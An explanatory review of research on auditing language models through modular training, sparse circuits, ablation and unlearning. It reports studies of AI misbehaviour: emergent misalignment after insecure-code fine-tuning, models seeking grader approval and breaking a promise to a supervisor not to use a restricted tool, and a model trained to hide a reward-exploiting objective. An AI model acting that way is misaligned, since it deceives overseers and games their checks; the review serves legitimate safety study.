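Gradient routing controls which weights can learn from which examples. In ordinary training, the network processes an example, and a backward pass then works out how to adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone and block parts of the backward pass with a mask m:

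output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here a is a unit's activity, and stop(a) has the same value but lets no adjustment pass back through it. The output equals a whatever the value of the mask m. But where m is 0, no adjustment from the example passes back through that unit to the weights that produced a. The developer chooses a mask for each kind of data.

One gradient routing experiment tested whether part of a network can hold only the information assigned to it. The researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. Using gradient routing and a penalty that favours small values, they directed what the network learned from the digits 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and what it learned from 5 to 9 into the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone.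 It succeeded on 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers held almost no usable information about those digits.

Language capabilities were harder to separate. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers chose 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and directed their updates into 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so they clearly mattered for far more than virology.

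After 32 steps of training on general text, and a little retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text, so the network had lost something specific to virology. The effect extended beyond the chosen words, since the gap was almost as large when the researchers excluded those words from the measurement.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". They suggest that labelled examples create useful units in the chosen region, and that the network then uses those units for similar unlabelled examples, which makes it less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. In another model, they directed only the word "California" into one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

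They also ran one part without its counterpart in a small grid game. They trained one expert to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, and the diamond expert alone steered the agent reasonably well even when only 1% of the squares had visible labels. This comes closer to a part working alone than anything in their language experiments, but the game is very simple.

### Removing biology from a language model

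Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The training treats three kinds of article differently:

| Article | During the forward pass | Weights that learn from it |
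|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network runs | Only the reserved weights |
| A random 10% of the others | The reserved weights are off | Only the remaining weights |
| The other 90% | The whole network runs | All weights |

The second row trains the network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less damage to its performance on other subjects. The third row allows for articles that contain some biology but are not labeled as biology.

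After training, the researchers deleted the reserved weights and compared the model with ones trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at predicting biology, as intended. This was true even when the comparison data also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, probably because biology from those articles had collected in the reserved weights. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

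The researchers tested the effect of missing labels in a smaller bilingual model by leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network meant to hold Spanish, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had effectively leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

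The biology that remains may also be easier to separate from everything else. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six similar Wikipedia models, using the masking for anywhere from none to all of the training steps, and kept the reserved weights in place. With more masking, the final layer's activity on biology became more distinct from its activity on other subjects. When they tried to erase biology with three standard methods, the most separated models lost about four times less other knowledge under two of the methods and 1.3 times less under the third, though the last difference is weak because the error ranges overlap. *DETER* (2026) instead suppresses a subject throughout the shared weights, which leaves no separate part to inspect.

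### Several removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several capabilities at once with a method called GRAM. Each layer has a large core MLP block that always runs, plus a small module for each restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject runs through the core and that subject's module. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. A developer can then offer the same model with different modules switched on for different users.

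They measure performance by asking how far through its training an ordinary model reached the same loss. A score of 0.8 means that the ordinary model got there after 80% of its training. These are the results for a small model trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 topics in separate modules:

| Method | Ordinary topics | Restricted topics left in | Restricted topics taken out |
|---|---|---|---|
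| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| One expert per topic, with no shared core (DEMix) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The network scored 0.77 on a removed topic, close to the 0.78 scored by models that never saw the topic. Models can reach this score without the topic because most of what predicts a story about aliens is ordinary English. The comparison therefore shows that the rest of the network has learned little from the restricted stories, though it may still be able to write one. DEMix did badly because each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data. A part that shares less with the rest of the network may be easier to audit, but it may also be much less capable.

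Roland and colleagues repeated the test with models of 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to data filtering but needed one training run instead of five. When only half of the data had labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, as expected from absorption. Removed subjects were also harder to recover through brief retraining than after conventional unlearning.

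The virology score stayed about the same when the researchers switched on the other three modules, although they had never trained the model with all four running. This is encouraging evidence that the modules' effects are additive, but the score measures average prediction loss and might miss a rare interaction between modules.

Models with a module removed did worse than ordinary models on the removed subjects, and the gap grew with model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives later training, such as training to follow instructions. They also warn that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

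Of the methods that change how a network learns, gradient routing has the best evidence that the rest of the network lacks the capability assigned to one part. There is much less evidence about that part alone. A reserved neuron or a virology module only adds to what the shared network computes, so the researchers always tested modules with the shared network running. In the language models, they checked only indirectly that the part contained nothing else, by showing that removing it did little harm to performance on other subjects.

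This limits what an auditor can do with a module. If a developer had put coding in a GRAM module, an auditor could remove the module and test whether the rest of the network still writes code. But the auditor would still have to inspect the core to check code the network writes with the module on.

### Training with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train networks so sparse that their circuits are small enough to trace by hand, without assigning capabilities to particular parts of the network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they keep shrinks gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over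 many neurons.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss while every other node stayed at its average activity. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that a component reads or writes. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall performance.

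One task is to close a string of text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
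2. In a later layer, an attention head decides where to look by comparing a signal from the current token, called the query, with a signal from each earlier token, called the key. The quotation-mark detector supplies the key and the query is constant, so the head looks at the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type from the opening mark to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

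Each task's circuit works with the rest of the network held at average values. The researchers also removed each circuit and left everything else running, which severely damaged performance on its task in the examples they tested.

Gao and colleagues have weaker evidence that the string circuit does nothing else. Its two neurons and two attention signals have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other tasks, and some of these four components do respond to other things in ordinary code. Still, an auditor could realistically check all 41 connections one by one. Other circuits have many more connections. The main components of one that counts nested brackets have 283, and the smaller components that Gao and colleagues left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

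Inspecting the bracket circuit still revealed inputs on which the whole model fails, which is what an auditor wants to find. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. The circuit estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They also predicted that a stray bracket in a comment would make it close a flat list with too many. Both predictions were right, and very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

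Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained, which perform tasks far simpler than writing a program. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using translators called bridges that convert either model's activity into the other's. In one test, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single. When they used a bridge to transfer that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on the punctuation after "while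 True" and "return True" had a weaker effect.

This suggests that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways. It doesn't show that the dense model closes strings with the same nine connections, or that it has no other route to the answer. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of input, such as cases of deception, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model. The sparse model would give an auditor something small enough to read, but the auditor would still have to show that the dense model behaves the same way for the same reasons.

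## Features and dispositions shared across tasks

A developer can direct virology text into its own module because someone can label the text, but deception has no subject matter to label. A model could deceive its user while writing code, translating a contract or explaining a diagnosis, and it could try to please whoever grades its work in any of these tasks. A tendency that can appear in many tasks is called a disposition. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the features behind a model's motivations as partly independent of its environment, because "they characterize the writer more than the situation". If so, the disposition an auditor most wants to find may not belong to any one task's subnetwork.

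### Grammar across languages

Comparing languages is a convenient way to test whether a model reuses components, because it has to do the same job with different words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, compared how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, agreement depends mainly on one attention head, which writes a signal for singular or plural into the residual stream, where a few neurons in the final MLP blocks read it. The signal is a single direction, the same in both languages, and it causally affects the model's predictions. *The Same but Different* likewise found evidence that models use one circuit for a grammatical process that English and Chinese share.

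In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and analysed them with the approach from Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work. A transcoder approximates the MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and an attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. The models used highly similar features across languages, with language-specific mechanisms for turning them into words.

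A fault in a shared part can affect many languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied questions that take several steps to answer, which models often get wrong in languages with little training data. They traced the errors to a common set of attention heads that failed to direct information to the neurons holding the relevant facts. Fine-tuning only those heads improved the answers. The benefits carried over between languages, and the models kept their general abilities. An auditor who examined each language separately could have reported this one fault several times.

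### The same fact in different formats

Facts don't always carry over well from one kind of question to another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked language models about the same facts in several formats, such as completing "The capital of France is", answering an open question, choosing from a list, or judging whether a statement is true. If a model stores each fact once and looks it up for every format, a fact it has learned in one format should also be available in the others.

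The researchers tested this on saved checkpoints from the training of two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A single store predicts that

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

Under this rule, once a model can reliably retrieve a fact in one format, it should be able to do so in any other format at which it is generally competent. For example, if the model can answer an open question about France's capital at checkpoint 40 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 60, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 60. In the smaller model, 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format broke this rule, and in the larger model 50.3% did.

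Separate storage is only one possible reason. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so a model might pick Paris from a list well before it could name Paris unprompted. Excluding true-or-false questions, 3% to 42% of the facts that the model could recognise appeared on time in another format, compared with 40% to 90% of the facts that it could produce. A single store of half-learned facts could explain some of this difference.

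Elhelo and colleagues then trained masks over attention heads and MLP neurons to find small sets of components that were necessary and sufficient for one fact in one format, but not for other facts or formats. In OLMo-2-7B, they tested facts about countries' official languages. Removing a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on its own fact and format, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. To test sufficiency, they replaced the country's name with placeholders and copied in the chosen components' activity from a normal run. This restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

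This is good evidence that each format has some components of its own, but weaker evidence that formats share little. The training penalised masks for disrupting other formats, which steered the search away from shared components. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways their masks don't capture. They also found that recognition formats were harder to separate from the rest than formats that require producing an answer.

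The separation weakened when models reasoned step by step before answering. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers but only 12% to 30% with reasoning. Removing another format's components, chosen to do the most damage, lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but 11% to 31% with reasoning. When it reasons, the model apparently reaches the fact through components that it uses for other formats. A model could therefore still recover a dangerous fact by reasoning after an auditor had confirmed that the developer removed it from direct answers.

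### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour on many others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise problematic answers to general prompts. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

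Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the training data presented as educational. The educational version is an especially useful control because it also contains vulnerable code. The change seems to depend on the apparent reason for writing that code, and such a reason could apply to any task.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found the effect in other subjects, in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. They attribute it to features that represent misaligned personas, meaning characters who behave badly. Amplifying one particularly influential "toxic persona" feature made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made a model less so.

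*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open-weight models before and after misaligned fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the personas people use to get round a model's safeguards. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model to nearly its original rate of such answers. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

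If the personas come from pretraining, they should be present before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports finding a persona subspace at that stage and compares its effects with those of random subspaces of the same size. This makes the subspace a plausible cause of the misalignment, not just a way to describe a model that has already changed. The paper also cites earlier evidence that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction in their activity, and that different narrow tasks change overlapping subspaces of the weights.

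A pre-existing persona would also explain why a model learns the broad change more easily than the narrow one. Fine-tuning could make the model write vulnerable code by strengthening a persona it already represents, or by building a new mechanism that inserts vulnerabilities into code and changes nothing else. The training examples are all code, so they don't penalise a change that also affects medical advice. Strengthening the persona may therefore reduce the training loss with a smaller adjustment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites 2026 work that describes broad misalignment as an easily reached solution, and proposes the persona subspace as the reason.

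*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the change to an erosion of safety alignment, but this explanation is incomplete if models without safety training are also affected. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas distinct, rather than only moving the assistant towards a bad one. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as each persona did before. If the assistant still becomes harmful while the other personas stay distinct, persona collapse isn't necessary for the effect.

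If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a few persona features, an auditor could measure those features to detect a problem that affects many tasks. OpenAI's toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before the researchers' tests of sampled answers did. If fine-tuning instead damages the whole system of personas, the auditor would need a broader measurement, and a normal reading on one feature would be less reassuring.

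### Pleasing the grader

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also acquire a general habit that looks like skill at the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. An auditor who inspected the network only on those levels could easily mistake the part that makes the agent run right for a part that makes it seek coins.

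A language model can make a similar mistake about its grader, the process that scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model then behaves like an aligned one.

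The researchers separate the two by changing what a model believes. They write synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks describing what the grader rewards and what someone else, such as the user or the developer, wants. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and the user wants for-loops. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is

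grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions instead of for-loops, and rate₂ is the same figure for the second copy. If the rates were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. Using two copies also helps to rule out the possibility that the documents simply made list comprehensions more prominent. The researchers avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

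They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports that the grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the gap changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

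The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. So the large gap comes mainly from the model becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test could then give a misleadingly good result if the model believed the test was grading honesty.

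Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. When the researchers trained models to favour the user, the grader or the developer, the method correctly identified the favoured party on short Python tasks.

The evidence is weaker on how general reward-seeking is. The trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model might reason about graders during agentic tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether one shared feature produces the pattern or each task has its own. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026)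 reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model does in its better-scoring attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behaviour gains from each batch of attempts:

gain = c · π · Ā

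Here π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, and c is a constant that depends on the training method. Ā is the behaviour's average advantage, which measures how much better those attempts score than others at the same problem. The gain is in the behaviour's log-weight, so repeated gains can make a rare behaviour common.

Suppose that reasoning about the grader occurs in 1% of attempts in every environment, and that each environment also has its own trick, which occurs in 5% of attempts and only in that environment. Both behaviors have the same advantage, and c · Ā is 1. With one environment, the trick gains 0.05 per batch and reasoning about the grader gains 0.01. If the developer spreads the same number of attempts over ten environments, each trick occurs in only 0.5% of all attempts and gains 0.005, while reasoning about the grader still gains 0.01. Reasoning about the grader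 now grows faster than any one trick, although its advantage has not changed.

The example assumes that a model that learns to reason about the grader in one environment will do so everywhere. *Physics of RL* explores this assumption in a more detailed toy model, where both reward-seeking and local skills can improve with practice and transfer between environments. In simulations, reward-seeking became more common as training became more varied, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving a local skill never helps a reward-seeking model do the same task.

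A commenter on the post pointed out that generality alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful abilities such as arithmetic, which also work in many environments. Another commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find. Both points are reasonable. Varied training could favour shared mechanisms without making reward-seeking the dominant one.

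Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a formal framework for this kind of question, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively how training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They present such measurements as a way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

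*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model is more likely to learn circuits that are simple and useful throughout training, and that developers could use particular training stages to select against harmful traits. This gives auditors a reason to track a disposition throughout training. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped predict how common it would be afterwards, but that its prevalence could change dramatically. Predictions were more accurate when they also included the advantage each behaviour gave under the reward.

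### Auditing the shared part

An auditor who examines only the coding subnetwork of a model that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code will see the vulnerable code but miss its cause if the persona features behind the misalignment are outside that subnetwork. Even if the subnetwork includes those features, the auditor can misread them, because a feature that represents a villain might look like a feature for security flaws when every prompt asks for code. The developer might then fix the code and leave the model's medical advice unsafe.

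An auditor has to test each suspicious feature on tasks outside the one under audit, because the same feature might be active when the model writes code, gives advice and talks about itself. Amplifying or suppressing the feature in all three settings would show whether it affects the model's behavior in each, which a correlation between its activity and bad answers can't establish.

Sharing can also reduce the work of auditing. If ten tasks each depend on 1,000 components of their own and 500 that all ten share, ten separate audits would have to cover 15,000 components. Inspecting the shared components only once reduces the total to 10,500. The auditor would still need to check how each task uses the shared components, since the same signal could have a different effect in another context.

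Some developers already monitor internal activity for traits that could appear in many tasks. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor for Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so an auditor can use such detections to decide where to look, but not to settle what the model is doing. A shared feature can also stay inactive throughout an audit, as a backdoor does when its trigger never appears.

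The choice of traits also limits what an audit can find. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that could do well in training, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. An auditor who found no sign of reward-seeking would still have to look for these other motives.

Developers may be able to make a shared trait easier to find by collecting it in one place. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adapts gradient routing to reinforcement learning. When a monitor detects cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that attempt to an adapter, a designated set of weights that the researchers remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, removing the adapter prevented cheating while preserving what the models had learned about the intended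 task. It could also prevent cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, much as the region that Cloud and colleagues reserved for a few virology words also absorbed related material.

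## What inspecting one part shows about the whole network

One bad part is enough to fail a model, but clearing the model requires completeness. The value of a clean result depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a dangerous flaw. Let c be the probability that such a flaw would lie inside the inspected part, and d the probability that the auditor would notice it there. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

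p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

Suppose p is 10%. If the part is complete (c = 1) and the auditor would notice 90% of the flaws in it, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.1%. If only half of the possible flaws would lie inside the part (c = 0.5), the same result lowers it only to 5.8%, and even a perfect inspection of the part would lower it only to 5.3%.

### Components that compensate

Ablation can miss an important component if the rest of the network compensates for its loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, and it is also known as self-repair.

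*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show why a removal with no visible effect is hard to interpret. One component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f:

y = x + f(x, u)

An auditor who removes the first component, setting x to zero, may see no change in y even though that component normally supplies the whole answer. This happens when f is zero in normal running but equals u when something disturbs x, so y always equals u. The auditor would also see no change if f always equaled −x, because the later component would then erase whatever the first one writes, and y would always be zero.

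Researchers estimate the amount of self-repair from

change in score ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

If a head directly adds 2 points to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 1.5, self-repair makes up for the other 0.5. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied this measure to one attention head while fine-tuning a model on the missing-name task. Self-repair grew steadily with training and then changed abruptly. The result covers a single head, but it suggests an auditor may need to repeat ablations after a model update.

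Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair most systematically in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and concluded that it was noisy and probably had no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have a single mechanism. In their account, the compensating components counteract the other component all the time, rather than switching on after it is removed, and removing it leaves them with less to counteract.

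Suppose one neuron adds 2 points to the right answer's score, and a later neuron responds to the first by subtracting 0.5. Removing the first neuron's signal eliminates both effects, so the score falls by 1.5 rather than 2, even though no backup took over.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claim it made. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons instead of deleting it:

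activity = m − (λ/2) · Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the current one. When λ is 1, the neuron behaves normally. When λ is 0, it no longer distinguishes true from false. When λ is −1, it has the activity it would normally have on the partner statement.

This scale shows a problem with ordinary ablation. If a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting it to 3 removes the distinction. Setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to a λ of −3, which pushes the neuron well past its usual value for a false statement and strongly reverses the signal the researcher meant to delete.

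If a later component switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution to the right answer should stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found that it usually followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that they counteracted the core. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B normally subtracted 2.1 from the score for the right answer, but added 3.9 when the researchers reversed the core's signal strongly enough. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads the researchers could test on the missing-name task followed the same rule, and all seven counteracted the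 core.

This explanation is convincing for these components, but the researchers had picked candidates whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The straight line also holds only between the normal signal and its full reversal. Two tasks are too few to establish that all self-repair works this way. If it does, an auditor could look for counterweights in the intact model, since the size of the slopes correlated fairly well with how closely the later component's input weights matched the core neuron's output. An audit of only the core neurons would cover about half of what determines the verdict and would miss the neurons that oppose them.

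Whole layers can also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. If two such contributions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

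The pattern was absent in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so it can't be the general explanation for self-repair. But the pattern also complicates positive findings, because an auditor who sees a suspicious feature in one layer's output can't assume that the model uses it. The next layer may remove it.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Developers would like to use an audit to decide what to repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested the assumption that the weights that store a fact are the ones to edit. The paper used causal tracing, a method that corrupts the model's representation of a prompt until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the activity at one place at a time. The places that bring the answer back are supposed to show where the model stores the fact.

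Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not help identify which MLP layer to edit to replace one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers where, according to the tracing, the fact was not stored. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were related to how well the edits worked, but the choice of layer predicted this far better.

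One likely reason is that an edit can change the answer without altering the original information. If a fact passes through several layers on its way to the answer, an edit at any of them might override it. Tracing shows where restoring activity is enough to recover an answer, which may not be where changing weights can produce a new one.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows that the behaviour was located where researchers made the edit. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues' experiment with random eighths of a model's weights gives a reason to doubt this, because researchers can evidently teach a network a task by changing randomly chosen weights. To show that a location is special, researchers would need the same kind of random control as in the test for necessity.

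Suppose a developer finds the mechanism that makes a model write vulnerable code and edits it until the model passes every test. The edit may have destroyed the mechanism, or it may have left most of the mechanism intact and only blocked its output.

### Capabilities that return after retraining

If an edit only blocks a capability, a little further training might unblock it. Researchers have tested this on unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods cut accuracy on the targeted material to below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. After one pass of training on similar but different material, accuracy was usually above 45%, and after five passes it was about 50%. The researchers infer that these methods mask knowledge without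 erasing it. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%.

Fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge even when the new data is not closely related to it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on an unrelated subject weakened unlearning, though less than fine-tuning on the same subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes models that regained some removed biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general text. An ordinary update could therefore accidentally undo a safety measure.

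Improvement after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because the model might have learned it afresh. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection. It also found that how well relearning worked depended considerably on the format of the data, and that efficient relearning could depend on knowing how the developers did the unlearning. A test could therefore overstate what survived if the retraining data teaches the model the answers, or understate it if the data is in the wrong format.

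A model that never learned the material is a useful control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) contrasts this case with models that had undergone unlearning. Training on harmless data that leaves out the removed content should not restore it in the control, but the unlearned models tended to recover it. This is much better evidence that something survived, since the new data didn't contain the answers. The paper attributes the recovery to similar syntax, which an auditor checking only for related subject matter could miss.

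Some removals last longer. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), one method held accuracy on the removed facts to 3% after further fine-tuning, both on unrelated data and on data chosen to make recovery easier. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five removed topics, and accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reduced recovery compared with another method that started at nearly the same accuracy. Without that match, a method that removed less could look more durable because there was less to recover.

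So a removed capability doesn't always return, and brief retraining also restored less when Roland and colleagues removed modules they had built into their networks from the start than when they used conventional unlearning. But an auditor who sees a capability disappear still has to find out whether it can come back, because a low score immediately after removal only measures what the model does with its current weights. The rest of the network may still contain what the capability needs.

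### Searching models for planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking someone to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

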